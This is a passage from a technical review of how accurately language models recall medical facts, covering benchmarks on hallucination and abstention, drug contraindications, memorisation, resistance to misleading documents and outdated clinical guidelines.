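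The last row shows that the objective only partly changed what the weights stored. On T-REx, accuracy without the database was 13.5 points lower than after ordinary pretraining, but the model still completed more than a third of the facts. It may have learned some from sentences that the lookups missed and guessed others from context. The biography results are weak evidence about storage, because an ordinary model of this size recalls so few biographical facts that accuracy had little room to fall.

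The database will repeat any error in the documents, such as a wrong date of 1931 for the bridge, but someone can find the entry and correct it without retraining the model. Zhao and colleagues also showed that deleting entries made a model forget invented authors without losing other abilities. They worked only with small models and with facts that fit a simple pattern of subject, relation and value. Much medical knowledge, such as when a drug is unsuitable for a patient, does not fit that pattern as easily.

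### How often deployed models answer, err and decline

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training, but outsiders can measure how models behave when they lack an answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, does this with 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including health. One question is how many arteries enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) test the models without search and tell them in the prompt to answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

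If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and declined answers, the benchmark reports

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index uses the same scoring as the three-way reward. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer fully correctly, not among all the answers it gave. Wei and colleagues use the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

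When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, which more abstention can't explain, so the newer models must also recall more facts.

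Any two of the three measures determine the third, so it is possible to estimate how often each model was right, wrong or neither. The table gives these estimates for two of the leaders and for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which took the 2025 version. All columns except the index are percentages, and the first three may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
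|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | −6 |

Gemini 4 Carbon has a low hallucination rate even though it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer, because declined questions count in the rate's denominator but not its numerator. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but was wrong over four times as often. As with o3 and GPT-5, the ranking depends on the penalty for an error. Claude Fable 5.1 would lead if there were no penalty, but if each error deducted 3 points, it would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

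A low rate doesn't even mean that most of a model's answers are right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower rates in 2025, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Declining questions keeps the rate low, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate but is not among the top three on the index, so it can't have answered much more than half of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the rest. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%.

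None of these overall figures is specific to health. Artificial Analysis compares models within each field on a colour scale that runs from the lowest score to the highest, so the colours show which model leads on health questions but not how often it is right. The overall leader may not be the best choice for health questions. In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found that models from three companies led the six fields.

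## How accurate recalled medical facts are

Licensing exams are the usual evidence that language models know medicine. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) reports that model accuracy on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) rose from 38.1% in 2021 to 95.8% in 2025. Singhal and colleagues published *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* in *Nature* in 2023.

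*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026 on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7% on MedQA, a set of USMLE questions. The weakest model scored 67.5%, above the 60% a human candidate needs to pass. MedGemma 4B, a medical model with only four billion parameters, answered 78.1% of all the questions correctly.

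Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues tried to score factual recall separately from other abilities. They asked ten models 63 open-ended questions about HIV, ranging from how it spreads to long descriptions of patients. GPT-4o scored each answer out of 5 against a reference answer approved by experts. Excluding a very small model that served as a check, the models averaged 4.06 for recalled knowledge, 3.75 for understanding the question and about 3.6 for reasoning. Scores for avoiding harm and demographic bias were higher, but they measure the absence of a fault, not an ability. Recall scores also stayed high on the most complex cases, where six models averaged more than 4.

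This is good evidence that recall was not the models' main weakness on HIV, which has an enormous literature. The marks follow a rubric and don't count facts, so they don't show that four fifths of the recalled facts were right. When GPT-4o graded without the reference answers, the marks it gave rose by 0.73 on average, so it had needed the references to notice many errors.

### What the answer options contribute

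An exam score depends on several abilities. MedQA questions average about 117 words, according to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026), and most of each question describes a patient. A model can have stored every relevant fact and still answer incorrectly because it reasons badly about the case. It can also choose the right option by ruling out the other three.

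Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the multiple-choice options and asked the models to write their own answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each answer matched the official one. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

Lucky guesses account for only a small part of this drop. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among four options on the rest. Its score is then

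k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 82.3% gives a k of about 76%, so lucky guesses would account for about 6 of the 31 points. Some of the remaining 25 probably come from answers that models can recognise but not produce, as in Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results. Others may arise because exam questions often ask for the best of the listed treatments, and without the list a sensible answer may differ from the official one. The true loss is therefore likely to be smaller than 31 points. The two MedGemma models had the largest drops, which suggests that their medical training helped them more with the exam format than with recall.

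Exams also give no credit for declining to answer. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave models medical exam questions with an added option to decline. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to make versions of the questions that lacked details needed to find the answer. Even models with high accuracy often failed to decline when they should have. Adding the option raised the models' measured uncertainty much more than removing the details did, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. The missing details were about the patient, so the experiment doesn't show whether models detect gaps in their stored knowledge.

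### Memorised questions and memorised text

MedQA is public, and many websites have copied its questions, so models may have seen them in training. To test for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded for about one question in four. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of their high scores. The test is indirect, because a model may infer a question from distinctive options without having seen it, or remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question. All the models scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, a set of similar questions posted since April 2022. The newer questions may be harder, or the models may have seen them less often.

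Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, removed answer options from MedQA questions and checked whether models could supply them. The open model gpt-oss-20B reproduced 14.2% of the missing options exactly, and 18.8% after fine-tuning on MedQA. The 14.2% could reflect earlier exposure to MedQA or good guessing, since a model with medical knowledge can often produce a plausible wrong diagnosis.

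They also measured how much medical text models can reproduce verbatim by giving each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checking whether its continuation matched the original for 30 tokens in a row. The Meditron models in the table are versions of Llama 2 trained further on medical text.

| Source of the passage | Llama 2 7B | Meditron 7B | Meditron 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.23% | 10.48% | 21.78% |
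| Abstracts of medical papers | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.59% |
| Full text of medical papers | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0.41% |

Much of the recited guideline text had no medical use. Of the 400 longer guideline matches the researchers read, 192 were the same disclaimer from WikiDoc, a medical website. Of 800 matches from all three sources, 185 contained information about drugs, patient care or biology. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that models lose the wording of passages that appear only once. Models retain the exact wording of a disclaimer that appears on thousands of pages, but almost never that of a research paper. If models learn facts from papers, they must usually store them in some other form.

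Memorised text can persist through further training and is sometimes harmful. Up to 87% of what models memorised during medical pretraining remained after fine-tuning on new tasks. Models fine-tuned on 10,000 hospital records also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected personal information.

### Single facts judged true or false

A more direct way to test stored knowledge is to ask about one fact at a time. *Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with facts from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a resource of the US National Library of Medicine. Zeng and colleagues report that UMLS combines 190 medical vocabularies and covers 3.49 million concepts. For each fact, Li, Wang and colleagues wrote one true statement and three false ones. They made the false ones by replacing the disease, drug or other object with a random item of the same type. Models then judged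 3,000 statements true or false.

Because three quarters of the statements were false, a program that always answered "false" would score 75%. The last column of the table corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on true statements and its accuracy on false ones. The same program would score 50% on that measure.

| Models | All statements | True statements | False statements | Average of the last two |
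|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 83% | 79% | 85% | 82.0% |
| Three GPT models | 83% | 69% | 88% | 78.5% |
| Two Claude 3 models | 77% | 78% | 77% | 77.5% |
| Four Llama 3 models | 68% | 39% | 77% | 58.0% |
| Three Qwen2.5 models | 59% | 46% | 63% | 54.5% |

The small Llama and Qwen models did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o and related models had clearly stored many of the facts but rejected almost a third of the true statements. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

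Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. Models judged 95% of statements about proteins correctly, but only 55% of those about hormones and 41% of those about signs and symptoms. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to rare terms such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing). Low-scoring subjects did tend to involve terms that appear less often in PubMed, a database of medical papers. But rarity alone can't explain a score of 41%, because random guessing would get about 50%. The models must have misinterpreted some statements, or the answer key must be wrong about some. The key treats a random pairing as false if it is missing from the team's collected facts.

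Calibration varied between models. Small general models such as Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 3B were overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others. Me-LLaMA was close to calibrated at probabilities above 50%, while another medical model, Meditron 7B, was overconfident between 40% and 80%. A doctor therefore could not have used most of these models' probabilities to decide which answers to check.

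The models usually understood the statements. GPT-4o accepted 64% of the true statements from memory, and 99% when the researchers added relevant facts from their collection to the prompt. Its errors on true statements when answering from memory must therefore have come mainly from facts it had not stored or could not recall.

### Facts that few papers mention

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, measured how rare each fact is. They took about 100,000 facts from SNOMED CT, one of the vocabularies in UMLS, and counted the PubMed documents that mention both concepts in each fact. For the fact that insulin treats diabetes, they would count the documents that mention both insulin and diabetes. Of the 28,375 facts in their test set, 81% had fewer than ten such documents, and only 210 had 1,000 or more. Most medical facts of this kind are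 therefore long-tail.

Models did worse on the rarer facts. BioMedLM, which was trained mainly on PubMed, was 22.9% less accurate in relative terms (like a fall from 40% to 31%) on facts that appeared in fewer than ten documents than on those that appeared in at least 1,000. This drop is small compared with the more than hundredfold difference in frequency.

The scoring may account for part of the gap. Many rare facts belong to questions with several right answers. High blood pressure, for instance, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. The paper's accuracy formula compares the model's most probable answer with the answer in the fact being tested, so a model that names stroke could be marked wrong when the expected answer is heart disease. Yi and colleagues identify the large number of such questions as a key reason for the poor results on rare facts.

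They then wrote the facts directly into the weights with ROME, the editing method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. When the question had the same wording as the edit, the edited models gave the new answer about 98% of the time for both rare and common facts. With other wordings, the rate was 68.4% for the rarest facts and 72.5% for the most common. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, nearly all the facts were encoded, but many were hard to recall.

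After editing, BioMedLM was still 16.2% less accurate on rare facts than on common ones. Editing stored every fact in the same way, so it should have removed most of the gap if missing storage had been the only problem. Some of the gap probably remained because pretraining had already reinforced the common facts more than a single edit could reinforce the rare ones.

### What a drug treats and who must not take it

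Texts may often mention two concepts together without any of them stating the fact that connects the two. A drug's name can also be common while particular facts about the drug are rare. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) examined two kinds of fact about the same drugs. An indication is a condition that a drug treats, such as type 2 diabetes for metformin. A contraindication is a condition that makes a drug dangerous, such as myasthenia gravis for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which can worsen patients' muscle weakness.

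The researchers drew three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical database. They then searched for the name of each condition in the drug's Wikipedia article, in up to 40 PubMed abstracts about the drug, and in the labels that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires. To compare the two kinds of fact within each drug, they used an odds ratio. With six facts for every drug, it simplifies to

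odds ratio = Σ (I⁺ · C⁻) / Σ (I⁻ · C⁺)

where the sums run over all the drugs, I⁺ and I⁻ are the numbers of a drug's indications that the text names and omits, and C⁺ and C⁻ are the same for its contraindications. A text that named two of the three indications of a single drug and one of its three contraindications would have a ratio of (2 · 2)/(1 · 1), or 4. A ratio of 1 means that the text favours neither kind.

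| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Complete FDA labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

Wikipedia and PubMed together mention indications about 1.8 times as often as contraindications, while FDA labels mention both about equally often. Search terms don't explain the difference in PubMed, because half of the searches were for harm and contraindications. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only sentences that stated how the drug and condition were related. But it was smallest, and not statistically significant, for drugs with 13 or more facts of the relevant kind in PrimeKG.

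A closed-book test then measured recall of 600 indications and 600 contraindications. A model had to choose the right condition from five, so guessing would score 20%. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications but only from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications.

A second set of questions was harder because most of the wrong options were conditions closely related to the correct one. Each question also had a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The table shows closed-book results as percentages. The last column excludes questions that a model declined.

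| Model | Indications: right | Contraindications: right | Contraindications: wrong | Contraindications: declined | Contraindications: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0 | 25.1 | 24.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7 | 12.8 | 19.7 | 67.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0 | 28.1 | 71.4 | 0.5 | 28.2 |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how safe these models are. Granite had the lowest accuracy but also gave the fewest wrong answers, because it declined two thirds of the questions. OLMo had the highest accuracy, but it answered almost every question and was wrong about twice as often as it was right. Abstentions do not fully explain why the models were less accurate about contraindications than about indications, since all four showed a gap of 9 to 28 points even on the questions they answered.

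### Whether the gap comes from the literature

Rayeed and colleagues conclude that models do badly on contraindications because ordinary text leaves them out. Part of their evidence is that the largest Qwen model did better on both kinds of fact when they appeared in Wikipedia.

| Kind of fact | Named in Wikipedia | Not named in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | 84.2% (101 facts) | 42.9% (499 facts) |
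| Contraindications | 40.0% (40 facts) | 26.2% (560 facts) |

These figures also show that naming can explain only a small part of the gap. If Wikipedia named contraindications as often as indications, and accuracy within each column stayed the same, the model's overall accuracy on contraindications would rise from 27.2% to about 28.5%, still more than 21 points below its accuracy on indications. On the harder questions, the gap also hardly changed when the researchers compared only facts that Wikipedia and PubMed named equally well.

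Counting which facts appear in Wikipedia may miss other differences in the training text. An article typically begins with a drug's main use and may repeat it many times, but it may mention a contraindication only once, in a long list. The general family of a condition is also more likely to appear in the text when the drug treats that condition than when the condition is a contraindication. Counting mentions of the family raised Wikipedia's coverage of indications by 14.1 points but its coverage of contraindications by only 1.7. A model that has learned that a drug treats infections can often guess which infection is the right option, but little comparable text would help it guess who must avoid the drug.

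The wording of the questions may also make models' recall look worse than it is. PrimeKG uses the word "contraindication" broadly, and the section of FDA labels with that heading names only 2.6% of the contraindications in the sample. Four people who read sentences about the rest classified more than 80% as warnings or precautions and about 10% as outright prohibitions. The questions, however, asked in which patients a drug "must not be given", so a model with the correct information that a drug only requires caution could reasonably decline to answer.

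Some of the harder questions also have wrong options that are very similar to the right answer. For ciprofloxacin, the right answer was "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", and the wrong options included two other forms of myasthenia. A model that had stored the fact that the drug is dangerous in myasthenia gravis could still only have picked the right form by chance. Questions about indications have the same problem, so it lowers both sets of scores but doesn't create the gap between them.

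There is stronger evidence that the models could use safety information supplied in the prompt. When the prompt included a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed that named the right condition, the three larger models improved by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. For contraindications, replacing the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from an FDA label that named the condition raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%.

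The study shows a large gap in models with up to 14 billion parameters, all several generations old. It doesn't establish that missing text causes the gap or that frontier models have it. Since OLMo's developers have released its training data, researchers could count how often each fact appears there and directly test whether missing text is the cause.

### Details from drug labels

More recent models have been tested on the contents of the labels themselves. Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff to build *FDARxBench*, a set of 17,223 questions about 700 prescription drug labels. One question is how taking the painkiller Zorvolex with food changes its absorption. The table gives accuracy on questions that can be answered from a single section of a label, first closed-book and then with the relevant passage in the prompt.

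| Model | Closed-book | With the right passage | Closed-book as a share of the score with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 36.9% | 79.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 81.0% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 81.7% | 36% |
| Llama 70B | 23.7% | 79.7% | 30% |
| Llama 8B | 0.2% | 77.7% | 0.3% |

The ten models averaged 22% closed-book accuracy. Models that do very well on licensing exams evidently cannot recall most details on a drug label. The exams mostly cover what every doctor should know, which textbooks and websites repeat, while the effect of food on one painkiller may appear in very few documents.

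Models scored lower with the passage than one would expect on a simple reading test, partly because of the grading. A language model marked the answers, and when people checked 19 of them, they found that it had rejected a third of those they considered right. It can't have been that strict throughout, or no model could have scored 80%, but its strictness probably lowered the closed-book scores too. The last column adjusts for this by treating the score with the passage as the highest a model could reach. Even with this adjustment, the best model recalled fewer than half of the facts.

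Closed-book accuracy was higher, at 34% on average, on questions that required two sections of a label, and GPT-5.1 got 51.5% of these right. This is odd, because recalling two separate facts should be harder than recalling one. Some of these questions must be answerable from general knowledge of how drugs work, so the closed-book scores don't measure recall of labels alone. Llama 8B answered almost none of either kind of question correctly, which looks more like a refusal to answer than a complete lack of knowledge.

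On the benchmark, some frontier models from late 2025 and 2026 still recall drug details poorly. But Xiong and colleagues do not report indications and contraindications separately, so the benchmark does not retest the gap reported in *LABEL*.

### When a false passage contradicts a stored answer

A model can recall a medical fact correctly in one prompt and get it wrong in another. Researchers in the HIV study added misleading remarks to some of the cases, such as a mention of a recent patient with similar symptoms who had lung cancer. The model NVLM-D averaged 5 out of 5 on that case without the remark and 2.6 with it, although it didn't diagnose lung cancer.

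In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026) tested this with whole documents. They collected 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight, and 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers. Models first answered from their weights alone, then with one or both documents from a pair. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No document | False document | True document | Both, true one first | Both, false one first |
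|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 42.3 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4 | 60.8 | 91.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

When given only the false document, GPT-4.1-mini failed on at least 47% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory. The figure was at least 17% for GPT-4o and at least 26% for Meditron3-8B. When GPT-4o received both documents, their order changed its accuracy by more than 13 points.

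The instructions contributed to these losses. Prompts that included a document instructed the model to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated a false claim was following instructions. If the false documents were clear, a model that always followed this instruction would have scored close to zero. The scores of 38% to 65% therefore show that the models sometimes resisted the documents and sometimes deferred to them. A fairer test of how firmly models hold their knowledge would use a prompt that asks for the true answer and says the document may be wrong.

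The scores without documents are also less impressive than they look, because the right answer was "no" in 73.5% of cases. A program that always answered "no" would have come within 9 points of the best model in the table. Some of the official answers are open to dispute. The answer on coffee is "yes", but the evidence behind it is only a statement that caffeine "might promote" weight loss.

Each model had the same weights in every column of the table, so a model that stopped answering correctly after reading a false document could still answer correctly without it. A chatbot with web search can therefore give a worse answer than it would have without searching, if the search returns an unreliable page. The models in this experiment are no longer current, and newer ones may resist false documents better.

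## Whether stored medical knowledge is out of date

Medical advice changes as new evidence comes in, so a model can accurately recall what a guideline recommended ten years ago and still give the wrong answer today. Two studies have tested how often this happens. One seems to show that models keep repeating old findings, and the other that they can no longer recall them.

### Why superseded findings may persist

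The training loss counts every token equally, whatever year it comes from, unless the developer gives recent text more weight. If seven documents in the training text recommend a treatment and three later ones advise against it, the loss therefore favours the old advice, unless something else distinguishes the documents. Other papers, news sites and patient leaflets have also had more years to repeat old findings.

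A model can do better if the text includes dates. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, studied this with invented people whose employers and other details change over time. They showed that

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = I(V; Y | F)

where F is the fact in question, such as a person's employer, V is its value, Y is the year, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the value. If half of a person's records name one employer, half name another, and the year always settles which, then using the year saves 1 bit per record.

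Small models trained on dated records from 2000 to 2024 in random order could answer questions about any of the years tested. When the same records were in chronological order, the models did best on the most recent ones and poorly on the rest. In chronological order, neighbouring records about a person nearly always agree, so using the year barely improves the model's predictions. A developer can therefore make a model favour recent facts by changing the order of the text.

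Web pages are harder to date than these records. Many have no date, and *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a web crawl from any given year also contains older pages. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) notes that standard models do not distinguish new text from old, and proposes attaching dates to text during pretraining. Models trained this way could later learn new facts without losing older ones, in a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch.

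### Reviews that changed their conclusions

Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess the research on a medical question, and updates many of them as new studies appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used the abstracts of reviews published between 2000 and January 2024 to test whether models' medical knowledge was out of date. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions.

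Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the research questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. These 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA, which lists the latest verdict and the most recent outdated one for each question. Two annotators, one a physician, checked and corrected all the verdicts in this set by hand.

One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011, the review concluded that large, properly randomised trials were needed, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019, it had concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk of another infection, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against antibiotic resistance. The verdict changed to "supported", so a model that still answers "not enough information" counts as outdated.

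That answer could also come from a model that has stored the 2019 conclusion but classifies "may be small" as too weak to count as support. The instructions for creating the verdicts required GPT-4o-mini to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers' certainty was low. The tested models received no such instruction, and one of their prompts included an instruction to say so if there was too little evidence. Some apparently outdated answers may therefore reflect a stricter standard of evidence.

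Eight models answered the questions without any supporting text. The table gives the share of answers that matched the outdated verdict, followed by F1 scores against both sets of verdicts. For each verdict, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's answers giving that verdict that were correct, and R is the share of questions with that verdict that the model answered correctly. Each score is the average F1 over the three verdicts, multiplied by 100.

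| Model | Outdated answers | F1 against outdated verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

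These shares are weak evidence of outdated knowledge, because a program that picked one of the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one about 33% of the time. With 512 questions, random picking would usually produce a share between 29% and 37.4%. Only the top three models fall outside that range.

Even those three models' figures may reflect a tendency to choose one verdict. The outdated verdict was "not enough information" for 237 of the 512 questions and "supported" for 152. Without using any medical knowledge, a program that always answered "not enough information" would therefore appear outdated on 46% of the questions, and one that always answered "supported" would appear outdated on 30%. The F1 scores don't show a clear preference for old findings either. Six models matched the outdated verdicts better than the latest ones, by at most 5 points, while Llama and OLMo matched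 the latest verdicts better.

### Better evidence that old findings persist

Vladika and colleagues also compared scores by year on the full set of questions. Five models' average score was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. The models' training text runs to about 2023, so missing text could explain a drop in the last year or two but not one that began in 2017. The decline fits the idea that older findings are better established in the weights. But the comparison did not hold the mix of verdicts constant, so the decline could also have other causes, such as more cautious conclusions in recent reviews.

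They then looked for a cause in OLMo 2's training text, which is public. The name of Cochrane's journal appeared in it 144,493 times. They also searched for the title of every review in MedRevQA, and the average number of matches fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. Older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, and the researchers suggest that this leads models to store them more firmly.

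The trace shows that older reviews are mentioned more often, but it doesn't connect those mentions to outdated answers. Updates of a Cochrane review often keep the same title, so a match may refer to either version. Su and colleagues also warn that exact searches miss passages that express the same knowledge in other words. OLMo had the lowest share of outdated answers of all eight models, and it matched the latest verdicts better than the old ones. A stronger test would count how often each version's conclusion appears in the text, then check whether the ratio of the two counts predicts OLMo's answers.

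Some of the models' explanations are more direct evidence. Mistral 24B answered that probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease, in very premature babies. It cited a 2014 Cochrane review, which did strongly support their use. The 2023 update called for further large, high-quality trials, and its verdict was "not enough information". Vladika and colleagues read many of the explanations and report that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, but they don't give a count.

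### Guidelines from different years

Medical societies replace their clinical guidelines every few years. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, linked successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 series. A language model then extracted recommendations that had clearly changed, and a second model checked them. The resulting benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions.

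One question is about how to assess a 45-year-old Korean woman for obesity under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline. She has a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement confirms excess fat and she has clinical obesity. Under the 2022 version, she is not obese, because her body mass index is below 25. The answer options for every question are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know".

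The researchers tested 14 models. The next table gives results, as percentages of answers, for six of them when the question named the newer guideline.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Either wrong alternative | "I don't know" or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
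| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 45.8 |

GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as the average wrong alternative, and Qwen2.5-7B about three times as often, which random guessing cannot explain. Models seem to have stored some of the old recommendations. However, part of the difference may arise because the outdated options come from real guidelines, while a language model invented the alternatives.

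Accuracy also fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became more recent. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because newer guidance appears less often in the training text. If a model depended on having read a guideline, it should do much worse on those published after its training text ended, but accuracy did not drop sharply at that date. This suggests that models can answer some questions without having stored the guideline, perhaps because they know of the research behind it or because the current option looks the most thorough.

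The researchers then changed only the year in each question, so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. The researchers suggest that models may have forgotten historical knowledge during training. However, a model that did not use the year would give the 2024 answer to both versions of the obesity question and get the 2022 version wrong, even if it had stored both rules. GPT-5 chose the older option in 37.7% of answers when the question named the older guideline and 15.1% when it named the newer one, so it used the year some of the time. Its errors could come from a lost recommendation, a lost date or a failure to connect the two.

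In another test, models had to answer whether a recommendation matched the latest guideline in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no consistent pattern in 78.2%. The test was strict, since each case required 54 yes-or-no answers. The percentages also imply that there were only 55 cases. The models that favoured the same recommendation in every year mostly favoured the newer one.

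### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. Vladika and colleagues asked for the current answer and counted old ones as errors, whereas TempoMed-Bench's low scores on historical guidance come from questions that asked for an old answer. The comparable TempoMed-Bench result is for newer guidelines, and both studies found that accuracy declines for more recent knowledge. They still differ on how often models give outdated answers, possibly because of differences in model age, source type or question format.

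The age of the models probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o. It gave the outdated verdict on 39.4% of the Cochrane questions but chose the outdated option on 7.6% of the guideline questions.

Newer models do not seem to be free of old guidance either. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tested several models from 2026 on MedGUIDE, an older benchmark based on US cancer guidelines. By then, only 43.8% of its official answers on non-small-cell lung cancer agreed with the latest guideline. A model can therefore score more than 43.8% only by giving some outdated answers, and

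share of changed questions with the outdated answer ≥ (score − 43.8) / 56.2

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1%, so it gave the outdated answer to at least 73% of the questions whose answers had changed. GPT-5.4 did so for at least 68% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 for at least 12%. These figures may exaggerate how outdated the models are, because a question written for an old guideline may not offer the new recommendation as an option, and the models' training data may have included the published answers.

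The type of source could matter because Cochrane reviews assess the strength of evidence, while guidelines recommend an action. Many reviews moved from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, and doctors may have been using the treatment all along. A model trained on descriptions of medical practice could then correctly describe what doctors do but not what the latest review concluded.

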